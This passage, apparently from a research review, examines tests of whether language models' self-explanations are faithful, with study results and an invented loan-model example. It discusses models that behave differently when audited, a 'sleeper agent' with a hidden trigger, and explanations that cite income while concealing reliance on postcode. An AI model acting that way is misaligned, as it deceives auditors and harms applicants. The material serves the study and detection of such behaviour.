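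Hong and Roth compared key sentences with random sentences from the same passage, using only Llama. Random sentences produced an average gain of 4.5 points, compared with 16.9 for key sentences, so the choice of sentence mattered. Llama's post-hoc explanations produced a gain of 3.2 points, slightly less than random sentences did.

The remaining 12.4 points may not be specific to Llama. A careful reader would often pick the same key sentence, because it usually contains the answer to the original question. The dataset also includes unanswerable questions that closely resemble answerable ones, so the same sentence may be relevant to both questions in a pair. Replacing Llama's key sentence with the one identified for another model would show how much of the gain depends on Llama itself.

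The gain also depended heavily on the predictor. When Hong and Roth replaced GPT-5-mini with DeepSeek-R1, the gain from Llama's key sentences fell from 16.9 to 3.9 points, while chains of thought still added 17.9 points.

### When the model and the attribution disagree

A disagreement doesn't by itself show that the model's explanation is unfaithful, because the attribution may be wrong or may measure something else. Suppose the second invented loan model, for which either the postcode or the income is enough, gives low income as its reason. Occlusion scores the income at 0, which seems to contradict the explanation, but the income's Shapley value of 0.40 supports it. Whether the explanation passes would therefore depend on which method the tester chose.

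Attribution methods also give conflicting results, as occlusion and LIME did on ChatGPT's judgments. Even a single method's results can be inconsistent. Teofili and colleagues used CERTA to score whole fields in a record and, separately, the words in them. When they ranked the fields by their average word score, the ranking correlated only weakly with the one based on CERTA's field scores, at 0.15 to 0.35 depending on the model.

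Some of these problems arise because the methods use inputs the model would rarely see in normal use. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removing words can make a text so unnatural that the model refuses to answer. Huang and colleagues had this problem with ChatGPT and had to instruct it to do its best even if a sentence made no sense.

A model may also infer what the tester removed. If it infers a low income from the applicant's job, the attribution will understate the effect of the stated income.

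Data in tables can become unnatural too. SHAP usually fills in a removed feature with values from other records, which can create impossible combinations. The loan applications that AlMarri and colleagues used contained both a grade from A to G and a more detailed sub-grade, so replacing one without the other could produce a grade A loan with a sub-grade of G4. The model's output for such a loan is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants.

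A tester can often settle a disagreement by changing the disputed factors to realistic values. If the disputed factors are income and postcode, the bank needs only three altered applications, one changing each factor and one changing both. Submitting each 30 times would take 90 requests, compared with the 440 that SHAP needed for a single applicant.

The model's own account can also reduce the computation needed for attribution by narrowing the set of factors to test. Teofili and colleagues collected self-explanations from three different prompts, kept the factors that were most often ranked highly, and ran the attribution methods on those alone. The results were nearly as good as a full search and took a fraction of the computation. But this shortcut could miss a factor that the model consistently leaves out, such as the postcode in the loan case, so the bank should add any factors it suspects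 for other reasons.

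## Whether consistency tests measure faithfulness

Removal tests, insertion tests and checks on proposed edits all compare a model's outputs with one another. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that such comparisons can't measure faithfulness. Their argument has four steps:

1. A faithful explanation accurately describes the process by which the model reached its answer.
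2. The usual tests give the model altered or specially built inputs and compare its outputs. They don't examine the process.
3. Different processes can produce the same outputs. A model might even produce its answers and its explanations through separate calculations that happen to agree.
4. The tests therefore measure self-consistency, which is agreement among a model's outputs, whatever process produced them.

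The definition in step 1 comes from Jacovi and Goldberg, and most people who design these tests accept it. Madsen and colleagues, for example, call their check on the edited résumé a "self-consistency check", but conclude that the explanation is faithful if the model's recommendation changes as requested.

Parcalabescu and Frank consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. They compare the tests to a police interrogation, in which a suspect may keep a false story consistent until the next question exposes a contradiction, so a pass is only provisional. They worry most about a "sleeper agent", a model that behaves well until a hidden trigger appears. Suppose the invented loan model decides by income during the year of an audit and by postcode afterward. Every test in the audit would support the explanation "The income is too low", but the same explanation would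 be false a year later.

More tests could in principle expose a hidden trigger. It is harder to deal with a model whose story holds on every possible input. Suppose two other invented loan models both refuse everyone who earns under 40,000 and approve everyone else:

- **The threshold model** compares the income with 40,000.
- **The proxy model** uses the income to estimate how likely the applicant is to live in a disfavored neighborhood. It refuses if the estimate is above 50 percent, which happens at exactly the incomes below 40,000.

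Both models write that the income is too low. Their decisions never differ, so comparing those decisions cannot tell the models apart. But the explanation leaves out why the proxy model uses income, which a regulator who suspects discrimination would want to know.

The argument is therefore right that outputs can't settle every question about process. How much this matters in practice depends on how often real models resemble the proxy model, and Parcalabescu and Frank do not try to estimate that. They also concede that looking inside a model might not be enough, because it is unclear how much the calculations behind an answer and its explanation can differ before the explanation counts as unfaithful.

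### CC-SHAP

To get closer to the process, Parcalabescu and Frank measure whether the same parts of the input influence the answer and the explanation. The idea builds on Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020), in *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*, who reasoned that words that matter for an answer should also matter for its explanation. The new measure, CC-SHAP, works as follows:

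1. Calculate a Shapley value for each token of the input (a word or part of a word), showing how much it raised or lowered the probability of the answer.
2. Do the same for each token of the explanation.
3. Convert the values into shares by dividing each one by the sum of their absolute sizes, then average the shares over all the tokens of the explanation.
4. Compare the shares for the answer with the shares for the explanation.

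If *a* is an input token's share for the answer and *e* is its share for the explanation, then:

CC-SHAP = sum of (a × e) / [√(sum of a²) × √(sum of e²)]

The score is 1 if the two sets of shares are in the same proportions, and it can fall to −1. In the invented loan case, suppose the postcode's share of the refusal is 0.80, the income's is 0.15 and the job's is 0.05. Two possible explanations might score like this:

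| Invented explanation | Postcode's share | Income's share | Job's share | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The income is too low." | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| "The postcode played no part." | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.99 |

The first explanation correctly gets a low score. The other is false but gets an almost perfect score, because the postcode strongly influenced the wording of the denial. CC-SHAP measures which inputs affected the explanation, not whether its claims are true. Nguyen, Ravfogel and Ranganath (2026) make the same objection to attribution tests in general in *What LLMs Explain Is Not What They Believe*. Averaging also gives every token of the explanation equal weight, so "is" counts as much as "income".

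CC-SHAP has practical advantages. It scores individual explanations, doesn't require anyone to judge whether an explanation mentions a particular word, and gives results that vary little between runs. However, it takes about four minutes per example and requires access to the model's probabilities.

The objection also applies to CC-SHAP, because Shapley values are calculated from outputs. If the threshold and proxy models gave the same probabilities for every masked application and every explanation, they would get the same CC-SHAP score. Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency that comes one step closer to faithfulness, and they don't claim that it avoids the objection.

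Other researchers intervene inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), which studies chain of thought, switches off selected internal features and checks whether the answer's probability falls. It also measures how far the probability recovers when only those features are kept, compared with keeping the same number of random features. A test like this might distinguish the threshold model from the proxy model, but only if the tester could inspect the network and find the feature that represents the neighborhood.

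### Why tests disagree about the same models

Parcalabescu and Frank ran seven existing tests and CC-SHAP on 11 open models and five tasks, with 100 examples per task. On e-SNLI, the share of Llama 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1 to 65 percent, depending on the test. But only one of the existing tests in that range applied to post-hoc explanations. The others applied to chain of thought, which could be more or less faithful than the same model's post-hoc explanations.

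The results for ComVE allow a fairer comparison, because Parcalabescu and Frank ran both of Atanasova and colleagues' tests of post-hoc explanations there. These are the shares of explanations that passed, for six of the models:

| Model | Insertion test | Explanation turned into an input |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 75% | 76% |
| Llama 2 7B, chat version | 86% | 19% |
| Mistral 7B, chat version | 75% | 48% |
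| Falcon 7B | 22% | 95% |
| Falcon 7B, chat version | 23% | 0% |
| GPT-2 | 35% | 100% |

The chat version of Llama 2 7B ranked first of 11 models on the insertion test and ninth on the other test. Two developers who each ran a different test could reach opposite conclusions about the model.

Parcalabescu and Frank present such disagreements as further evidence that the tests don't measure faithfulness. This evidence is weaker than their main argument, because the tests are designed to detect different faults. An explanation can mention an inserted word but lack enough information to reproduce the answer. The results of the existing tests also varied considerably when the researchers repeated them three times.

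Some scores mainly reflect how little a model reacts to anything. Altering GPT-2's chain of thought hardly ever changed its answer on e-SNLI. The model therefore scored 100 percent on the test that paraphrases the reasoning, where an unchanged answer counts as a pass, and 0 percent on the test that adds mistakes to it, where an unchanged answer counts as a failure.

In *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026) used two faithfulness metrics, one of them from Madsen and colleagues, to choose which self-explanations to include as examples in prompts. The metrics often disagreed substantially, and this affected which examples the researchers selected.

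Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, argue that tests can disagree even when all of them are accurate. Requiring an explanation to reflect the model's behavior leaves open, among other things, exactly what the explanation claims and which comparisons bear on that claim. They prove that comprehensiveness and sufficiency can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. They analyze only attributions and lists of important features, but the same ambiguity affects free-text explanations.

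Their case study is the notice that American lenders must send to rejected applicants, giving the principal reasons for the refusal. In the invented case where an applicant's postcode and income are each enough for a refusal, a notice that cites low income is correct if it means that the low income was sufficient on its own, but wrong if it means that a higher income would have brought approval. An applicant considering a better-paid job will probably read it the second way, so a test for these notices should check whether raising the income changes the decision.

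### Defining faithfulness by prediction

One reply to Parcalabescu and Frank is to define faithfulness by behavior. Mayne and colleagues in effect do this when they treat an NSG of 1 as perfect faithfulness. They compare a self-explanation to the simple model that LIME fits, which is useful if it predicts accurately, even though it works differently from the model it explains. On this view, an explanation that let people predict everything the model would do could not be missing anything.

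The definition works well in the original hypothetical loan case. The refusal at 60,000 counts against the explanation, and the bank can discover the postcode's role without looking inside the model.

It works less well for the proxy model. Applicants lose nothing, because an income of 40,000 gets approval under either model. But the regulator still doesn't learn that the income stands in for the neighborhood. The difference could also matter to the bank if people move and it updates the model's information about neighborhoods, because the proxy model's cutoff might then shift to 45,000, while the threshold model's would stay at 40,000. An explanation can therefore predict everything a model does now and still omit something that affects what a later version will do.

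Mayne and colleagues don't fully abandon the older definition either. In their LessWrong summary, they say they study whether an explanation accurately describes the model's true reasoning process, regardless of whether the explanation helped produce the answer. If so, prediction is a way to measure faithfulness, and the objection applies to inferring the process from accurate predictions. Wang (2026) similarly argues in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* that a model's accurate predictions of people's decisions do not alone explain why people make them.

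### Whether an inconsistency refutes an explanation

Another reply is that failing a test is still evidence of unfaithfulness, even if passing one proves little. If faithfulness requires consistency, as Parcalabescu and Frank believe, an inconsistent explanation must be unfaithful. Much of the evidence from earlier tests would then stand, since many of their main findings are failures. In the invented loan case, the refusal at 60,000 would refute the explanation "The income is too low" even if nobody could inspect the model.

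However, this assumes that the model decided both applications in the same way. It might have refused the first because 30,000 was below the guideline, then refused the second for its postcode once the income was high enough. The explanation would then have been correct about the first decision. Parcalabescu and Frank themselves note that a model could give contradictory answers while using the same internal parameters for both, which makes it less clear that faithfulness requires consistency.

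In the loan case, the tester also restored the income to 30,000 and changed only the postcode, and the model approved the application. The low income was therefore not enough for a refusal. It was not necessary for one either, since the model still refused when the tester raised the income to 60,000. Together, the two results are much stronger evidence against the explanation than the refusal at 60,000 alone.

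Herrewijnen and colleagues raise a more general doubt about inferences from altered inputs. They argue that these rest on three assumptions, which Jacovi and Goldberg had identified, and that language models violate all of them:

| Assumption | Problem with language models |
|---|---|
| Two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. | Even one model can give different answers and explanations on different runs. |
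| A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs only if its reasoning is similar. | Removing a comma can change the answer, although the input looks the same to a person. |
| Some parts of the input matter more than others, and they contribute independently. | The model may ignore the input and answer from general knowledge. |

Herrewijnen and colleagues conclude that existing tests are unsuitable for self-explanations. That conclusion is stronger than the problems warrant, because a tester can measure randomness and sensitivity to wording separately. Suppose the bank submits 30 harmless rewordings of the invented application and 30 versions with a different postcode. If the rewordings lower the refusal rate by 3 percentage points and the new postcode lowers it by 55, sensitivity to wording can't account for the effect of the postcode. Herrewijnen and colleagues also recommend treating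 such sensitivity as a distinct source of variation. They accept that an explanation is unfaithful if it attributes an answer to certain features and masking those features doesn't change the answer.

Herrewijnen and colleagues want researchers to assess actionability as well, meaning whether an explanation helps people make informed decisions and take effective action. They describe this as a complement to faithfulness, since nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation. For example, a loan applicant might spend two years raising their income because an explanation wrongly gave low income as the reason for their rejection.

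But one use they recommend seems not to require faithfulness. They suggest people treat self-explanations as arguments to evaluate, not as reports of how the model decided. A loan officer could check "The income is too low" against the bank's guidelines and then make their own decision. The argument could be useful to the officer even if the model had relied on the postcode.

### Testing the tests on edited models

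To find out whether a test works, researchers need explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, created them by editing the facts stored in models. In one example, they edit one copy of a model to store that Rihanna is a researcher and another to store that she is a lawyer, then ask both whether she is a singer. Both should answer no, but for different reasons, so "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy and an unfaithful one for the second.

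A good test should give the faithful explanation a higher score. Zaman and Srivastava measure how often this happens:

diagnosticity = pairs in which the faithful explanation scores higher / all pairs

They consider 0.5 the level of guessing. They used four tasks: checking facts, completing analogies between cities and countries, counting objects of a given kind, and answering questions that need several steps. They wrote the explanations to match the edits instead of relying on what the models produced. In each cell below, the first figure is for Qwen 2.5 7B and the other is for Gemma 2 9B:

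| Test | Facts | Analogies | Counting | Several steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-hoc: CC-SHAP | 0.55 / 0.54 | 0.35 / 0.90 | 0.55 / 0.47 | 0.48 / 0.56 |
| Post-hoc: simulatability | 0.01 / 0.08 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.01 / 0.02 |
| Post-hoc: random insertions | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
| Chain of thought: CC-SHAP | 0.56 / 0.60 | 0.32 / 0.94 | 0.54 / 0.51 | 0.49 / 0.54 |
| Chain of thought: paraphrase it | 0.56 / 0.56 | 0.56 / 0.51 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.51 / 0.54 |
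| Chain of thought: cut it short | 0.75 / 0.42 | 0.50 / 0.30 | 0.47 / 0.29 | 0.49 / 0.47 |
| Chain of thought: replace it with dots | 0.82 / 0.28 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0.43 / 0.27 | 0.52 / 0.47 |
| Chain of thought: add mistakes | 0.49 / 0.41 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.58 / 0.42 | 0.44 / 0.55 |

CC-SHAP did best among the tests of post-hoc explanations, but its scores were mostly close to 0.5. Paraphrasing was the most reliable test overall and was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight comparisons, though never by much. No test was significantly better than guessing on the questions that needed several steps.

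The scores near zero look worse than they are because ties count as failures. A pair is a success only if the faithful explanation scores strictly higher, and these tests probably tied on nearly every pair. The simulatability test measures how well an explanation helps another model guess the answer to the same question. Both explanations about Rihanna support "no", so they help equally. The insertion test checks for a random word that neither prepared explanation is likely to contain. If ties received half credit, a test that always tied would score 0.5 instead of 0.

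Ties may also explain much of why tests with graded scores did better than pass-or-fail tests. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced Qwen's chain of thought with dots on the factual questions, the graded version of the test scored 0.82 and the pass-or-fail version 0.01.

The near-zero scores therefore show that these two tests can't distinguish faithful explanations of this kind from unfaithful ones, not that they give higher scores to the unfaithful ones. The scores also provide little evidence about NSG, which uses guesses about different inputs, or Phi-CCT, which compares many insertions, since neither was tested.

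The edits are another weakness. In the main experiments, Zaman and Srivastava edited the model only by adding the new fact to the prompt. To check that this worked, they measured how often the edited model gave the faithful explanation a higher probability than the unfaithful one. It nearly always did for the factual questions, but less than half the time for the analogies, perhaps because the edits conflicted with widely known facts. For the analogies, the labels "faithful" and "unfaithful" may therefore often be wrong, and CC-SHAP's scores of 0.35 and 0.90 are hard to interpret. Even a successful check shows only that the model gives the faithful explanation a higher probability, not that the fact in it determined the answer.

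On three of the tasks, the researchers also changed Qwen's internal parameters instead of its prompt. The average scores were lower, but the pattern across tests was similar, with correlations of 0.90 to 0.96.

A bank could run a similar check with decisions instead of facts. It could train one version of its loan model to refuse people for low incomes and another to refuse them for their postcode, then choose an applicant whom both versions refuse. A good test should score "The income is too low" higher for the first version and "The postcode is wrong" higher for the second. The bank could use each version's other decisions to confirm what it had learned, as Plunkett and colleagues did with trained weights. The labels would then be more reliable than if they were based on a fact added to a prompt.

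### Whether the stated reason is enough

Nguyen and colleagues ask whether a free-text explanation is sufficient, meaning that it contains enough information to account for the output. When an explanation is a list of important words, a tester can keep those words and vary the rest of the input. A free-text explanation does not identify which words to keep, so the researchers instead consider all the other inputs that could have received the same explanation. If the explanation is sufficient, the model should treat those inputs the same way.

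They prove that the result can depend on which inputs the tester considers. Unless every input that fits the explanation leads to the same output, the explanation can be sufficient for one collection of inputs and insufficient for another. Suppose 100 applicants could all be told "The income is too low", and the invented loan model refuses only those from the disfavored postcode:

| Invented group of 100 applicants | From the disfavored postcode | Refused |
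|---|---|---|
| Local branch | 98 | 98 |
| National website | 20 | 20 |

The same explanation from the same model is nearly sufficient at the local branch but far from sufficient on the website.

Nguyen and colleagues give the explained model the explanation, have it write alternative inputs that fit, and compare its outputs on those inputs with its original output. This should favor the model, because the alternatives reflect its own beliefs about what the explanation covers. The explanations were still insufficient, and larger or more accurate models did no better. The models' internal states also contained information about whether an explanation was sufficient, so inspecting those states might help identify insufficient explanations.

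An explanation can be faithful without being sufficient. Wiegreffe and colleagues had already argued that it isn't fair to require sufficiency of every free-text explanation, because people often write explanations that add to the question instead of repeating it. For example, "the income is too low" leaves the size of the loan unstated. If a model wrote an alternative application with a low income but a very small loan, and then approved it, this would show that its explanation was incomplete, but low income might still have been the real reason for the original refusal.

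### Tests that need models to make mistakes

Some of the best-known tests also work only on models that are easy to mislead. A tester adds a hint such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and checks whether the model changes its answer without mentioning the hint. Mayne and colleagues report that newer models are rarely swayed by such hints. Claude Opus 4 began to ignore them reliably, and Anthropic stopped using the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5, writing in that model's system card that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness".

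Mayne and colleagues call this the vanishing signal problem, and they extend it to tests that look for errors in a model's reasoning. To see how it arises, suppose a tester adds "A senior manager would refuse this" to 1,000 applications that two invented loan models would otherwise approve:

| Invented model | Decisions the hint changes | Explanations of those decisions that mention it | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
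| Older | 300 | 90 | 30% |
| Newer | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The newer model's share is based on only four cases, so one more mention would double it. A tester could instead measure how often, across all 1,000 applications, a manager influenced the decision and the explanation didn't mention it. That figure falls from 21 percent to 0.3 percent, but the drop reflects the newer model's greater ability to ignore managers rather than better explanations. The model could still be deciding by postcode and attributing its refusals to income. This test would miss that because, as Nguyen and colleagues point out, tests that target a particular feature can only detect failures that involve that feature.

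The problem does not affect every consistency test. A good loan model should change its decision when an applicant's income falls far enough, so a tester can still check whether its explanations reflect this. Mayne and colleagues expect NSG to stay informative because it likewise depends on ordinary differences between inputs rather than on mistakes.

NSG could also be uninformative when a question has a clear right answer that the model nearly always gives. A predictor who knows the answer then hardly needs the explanation, however faithful it is. Most of the tasks Mayne and colleagues chose are less exposed to this problem. For example, a short description of an employee doesn't determine whether she will leave her job, so two capable models can reasonably disagree about it.

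## How results differ between models, sizes and subjects

Anyone choosing a model for decisions like the bank's would want to know which ones explain themselves best. Madsen and colleagues concluded in 2024 that this depended on the model, the task and the kind of explanation. Later studies covered many more models, and several asked whether larger ones give more faithful explanations. They reached conflicting answers, partly because they used different tests:

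- Mayne and colleagues measured NSG, the share of predictors' errors that explanations remove.
- Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, used Phi-CCT and F-AUROC, which check whether explanations favor the inserted words that changed the answer.
- Parcalabescu and Frank used CC-SHAP, which compares the inputs behind an answer with those behind its explanation, and also the original insertion test.
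- Matton and colleagues correlated the effect of each concept with how often explanations cited it.
- Kalyvas and colleagues counted how many of a model's proposed edits changed its answer.

In the table, B stands for billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

| Test | Models | Effect of size | Main figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSG | Qwen 3, 0.6B to 32B | Rises at every step | 11.0% to 35.6% |
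| NSG | Gemma 3, 1B to 27B | Rises, then levels off | 17.5% at 1B, 36.5% at 4B, 34.9% at 27B |
| NSG | GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5.2 | No clear trend | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% |
| NSG | Claude 4.5 Haiku, Sonnet, Opus | No clear trend | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% |
| NSG | Gemini 3 Flash, Pro | No clear trend | 30.8%, 28.4% |
| Phi-CCT and F-AUROC | 75 models from 13 families | Rises | Larger models score higher within families |
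| CC-SHAP, post-hoc | Llama 2 and Falcon, 7B to 40B | No clear trend | Larger model ahead in 9 of 12 comparisons |
| Insertion test | The same models | No clear trend | Larger model ahead in 2 of 12 comparisons |
| Concept correlation | GPT-3.5, GPT-4o | Falls | 0.75 to 0.56 on social questions, 0.50 to 0.34 on medical ones |
| Validity of edits | Llama 3, 1B to 70B | Rises | 4% to 89% on film reviews |

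### Where size stops helping

Nearly all of the improvement in Gemma 3 comes between the 1B and 4B models. The 4B model has the highest NSG of the 18 models that Mayne and colleagues tested, although its lead over GPT-5.2 is within the margin of error. The Gemma model may have had a small advantage because one of the five predictors was Gemma 3 27B, which seemed to favor explanations from its own family. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the sizes of their main models, so the size comparisons within GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 are based on the assumption that the more expensive versions are larger.

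Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves poorly, but that size matters little beyond a modest level of capability. A weak model can score low because it gives almost the same answer to every question in a dataset, as the smallest Qwen model did. If the invented loan model refused everyone, the explanation "The income is too low" would lead predictors to expect approvals for richer applicants, and they would be wrong every time.

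The trend also depends on what predictors know before they read the explanation. In the main test, they had already seen the model's original answer. In another version, they started with only the new question, then received the original question, the answer and the explanation together. In this version, the smallest Qwen model had the largest gain in its family. Its behavior was so unusual that a single example taught the predictors a great deal, but the gain includes what they learned from the answer as well as from the explanation.

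Letting a model reason more made little difference. The researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 at four levels of reasoning, from none to high. NSG rose slightly for Claude and showed no trend for GPT-5.2. Across eight commercial models, longer reasoning was weakly correlated with less helpful explanations (correlations between −0.018 and −0.061). Question difficulty could explain this, since harder questions may require more reasoning and also be harder for predictors.

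### Longer explanations and instruction tuning

Siegel and colleagues made the broadest comparison, covering 75 models. They tested 34 pretrained models, which have only learned to continue text, and the instruction-tuned version of each, which was trained further to follow requests. The other seven were commercial models. They give the largest size as 72B, but their list of models includes a 110B version of Qwen 1.5. They made 20,000 insertions for each of the three datasets and tested every instruction-tuned model with 20 combinations of prompt settings.

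Larger models scored higher within each family, and all the measures rose with accuracy on the task. When larger and smaller Qwen 2.5 models mentioned uninfluential words at the same rate, the larger ones mentioned more of the influential words, so their higher scores were not just due to longer or shorter explanations.

Asking one model for longer explanations has a different effect. It misses fewer of the factors that mattered, but mentions more of those that didn't. Suppose a tester makes 200 insertions in invented loan applications, and 20 of them change the decision:

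| Invented instruction | Influential insertions mentioned | Others mentioned | Missed factors | False mentions | Phi-CCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Be concise" | 6 of 20 (30%) | 9 of 180 (5%) | 14 | 9 | 0.28 |
| "Be comprehensive" | 16 of 20 (80%) | 81 of 180 (45%) | 4 | 81 | 0.21 |

Phi-CCT is higher for the concise explanations here. If half the insertions had changed the decision and the percentages had stayed the same, it would be higher for the comprehensive ones, at 0.36 versus 0.33. The F-AUROC for the two instructions together is 0.72 in both cases. For an applicant, the better length depends on whether it is worse to miss the real reason or to read several irrelevant ones.

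The same trade-off explains much of the apparent effect of instruction tuning. Instruction-tuned models seemed more faithful on ECQA, while pretrained models scored highest on e-SNLI. The pretrained models were shown ten examples with human-written explanations and imitated the length of those explanations, which were longer than the instruction-tuned models' explanations on ECQA and shorter on e-SNLI and ComVE. So the pretrained models mentioned more of both kinds of word on ECQA and fewer on the other datasets. Instruction tuning made length easier to control, but didn't clearly make models better at distinguishing the two kinds of word.

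Parcalabescu and Frank found a more consistent advantage for chat models, which are tuned for conversation. In their main results for e-SNLI, ComVE and a task about ambiguous pronouns, the chat version scored higher than the base version in 13 of 15 comparisons on post-hoc CC-SHAP and in 11 of 15 on the insertion test. However, their prompts contained no solved examples, and a base model may do badly without examples of the kind of explanation required. This could explain why the advantage was less consistent when Siegel and colleagues supplied examples.

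### Why the studies disagree about size

The choice of test can reverse the result for the same models. The table compares Llama 2 7B with 13B and Falcon 7B with 40B, in base and chat form, on the same three tasks, which gives 12 comparisons. The larger model did better in nine comparisons on CC-SHAP, with one tie, but in only two on the insertion test. But each score is based on only 100 examples, and Parcalabescu and Frank conclude that they can neither detect nor rule out a relation with model size.

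The test can't be the whole explanation, because Siegel and colleagues also included the original insertion test, and their scores rose with size. The range of sizes probably matters too. Siegel and colleagues' models started at 0.5B and the Qwen 3 models at 0.6B, while the smallest Llama 2 and Falcon models had 7B. A study without very small models would miss much of the improvement that Mayne and colleagues observed.

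The fall in faithfulness that Matton and colleagues report is the weakest evidence of a size effect, because it comes from three commercial models of undisclosed size whose scores are too uncertain to rank. GPT-4o's lower scores could also reflect its safety training rather than a general decline in larger models, since its explanations often left out that training's influence.

The choice of task may affect results because it determines whether a plausible explanation is also faithful. Siegel and colleagues used common-sense problems and point out that there may be one natural way to solve them. If so, a larger model is more likely to solve them that way, and a human-style explanation will then happen to describe the model correctly. They propose testing this by using problems with several plausible solutions and inserting words that affect only some of those solutions.

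Larger models weren't always more accurate on the tasks Mayne and colleagues used, so their results allow a partial check of whether higher accuracy explains higher NSG. Between the 8B and 32B versions of Qwen 3, average accuracy on the six datasets with known answers fell from 62.3 to 55.1 percent, but NSG over all seven datasets rose from 29.2 to 35.6 percent, so higher accuracy can't explain that rise. The larger model may still have reasoned more often in ways the predictors expected, even when it was wrong.

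The effect of model generation is harder to assess because the studies with the most models used different tests on different generations. Siegel and colleagues found that scores rose with size within the Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 families, while Mayne and colleagues found no such rise in Gemini 3. Measuring NSG and F-AUROC on the same models would show whether the difference comes from a change in Gemini or from the tests.

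Siegel and colleagues say that explanations may keep improving as models grow, without special training. They warn that this might not apply when people would disapprove of a model's real reasons. For example, a larger model that assesses loan applications could get better at mentioning ordinary factors, such as a permanent job, and still not mention that it relied on the applicant's postcode.

### Changes during training

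Most developers release only the finished model, which makes it hard to tell when explanations improve. Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception because its developers also released copies saved at different stages of training. Mayne and colleagues measured NSG for the 7B and 32B models at these stages:

| Stage of training | What the model learns from | NSG |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining to the final base model | Large collections of text, then selected data and long documents | Flat or falling |
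| Supervised fine-tuning | Examples of an assistant's replies | Start of a general rise |
| Preference training | Pairs of better and worse replies | Continues to rise |
| Reinforcement learning | Rewards for correct answers in areas such as mathematics and coding | Highest, at 34.3%, for the 32B reasoning model after extended training |

The developers first fine-tuned all the models on examples that included reasoning, then trained some of them further on examples without it. This extra step was the only one in which NSG fell, and it rose again in the later stages.

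None of these stages specifically rewarded faithful explanations. The improvement could come from better explanations or from more consistent answers, which raise the highest possible NSG. Collecting repeated answers from each saved copy of the model would help distinguish these two causes. Mayne and colleagues caution that other model families may not follow the same pattern.

### Which models mislead predictors most

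For ten models, Mayne and colleagues report how often explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong:

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 63.8% | 17.5% | 12.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.0% | 34.9% | 6.2% |
| GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 32.8% | 8.4% |
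| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 72.0% | 26.8% | 8.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 30.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 28.4% | 7.8% |

The smallest models are clearly the worst, but the rates don't otherwise follow NSG. Gemini 3 Flash has the lowest rate, although GPT-5.2 has a higher NSG. Flash was also the easiest of the 18 models to predict without an explanation, so every predictor had fewer cases to get wrong. Gemini 3 Flash and Gemma 3 27B, the two models with the lowest rates, were also among the five predictors. If a model is better than others at guessing its own answers, its explanations will meet the definition less often, so small differences between the leading models may not mean much.

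A model's stated confidence gives some indication of when its explanation will help. The researchers asked the models to rate their confidence as high, medium or low. Across all models, explanations raised predictors' accuracy by 11.9 points at high confidence, 10.2 at medium and 4.5 at low. The difference between high and medium was larger for some commercial models, such as Claude Opus 4.5 (16.8 versus 8.9 points), while smaller open models showed no consistent pattern.

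The models were right less often when they reported high confidence (57.3 percent) than when they reported low confidence (67.8 percent). A loan officer could therefore reasonably treat high confidence as weak evidence that the explanation is informative, but not as evidence that the decision is right.

### Medical, financial and moral questions

Averaged over the 18 models, NSG ranged from 6.0 percent on the moral dilemmas of Moral Machines to 42.8 percent on the diabetes data. The range across models was narrower, so a bank choosing a model would learn more from testing candidates on loan applications than from comparing published averages.

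Explanations of moral choices sometimes made predictors less accurate. The two smallest Qwen models and all four Gemma models had a negative NSG on Moral Machines. The lowest reported figure was −30.4 percent for Gemma 3 12B, which means predictors made about 30 percent more errors with its explanations than without them. On Moral Machines, a model's own explanations raised NSG by only 0.9 points more than another model's did, compared with 4.6 points on breast cancer and 4.0 on heart disease and income.

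The moral subject matter may not have caused the low score. The researchers built the Moral Machines pairs differently from the others, and some of the dilemmas are close to ties. Mayne and colleagues say the score agrees with the finding of Matton and colleagues that models are less faithful on ethical issues. But all three models in that earlier study scored higher on questions about social stereotypes than on medical ones, so the two studies don't show a common pattern.

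Within each dataset, Mayne and colleagues looked for features that often changed in highly misleading cases. They calculated a relative risk:

relative risk = share of cases that are highly misleading when the feature changes / share when it doesn't

Suppose a test contains 1,000 pairs of loan applications. The postcode differs in 200 pairs, and 24 of these (12 percent) are highly misleading. The postcode is the same in the other 800, and 64 of these (8 percent) are highly misleading. The relative risk for postcode is 12/8 = 1.5.

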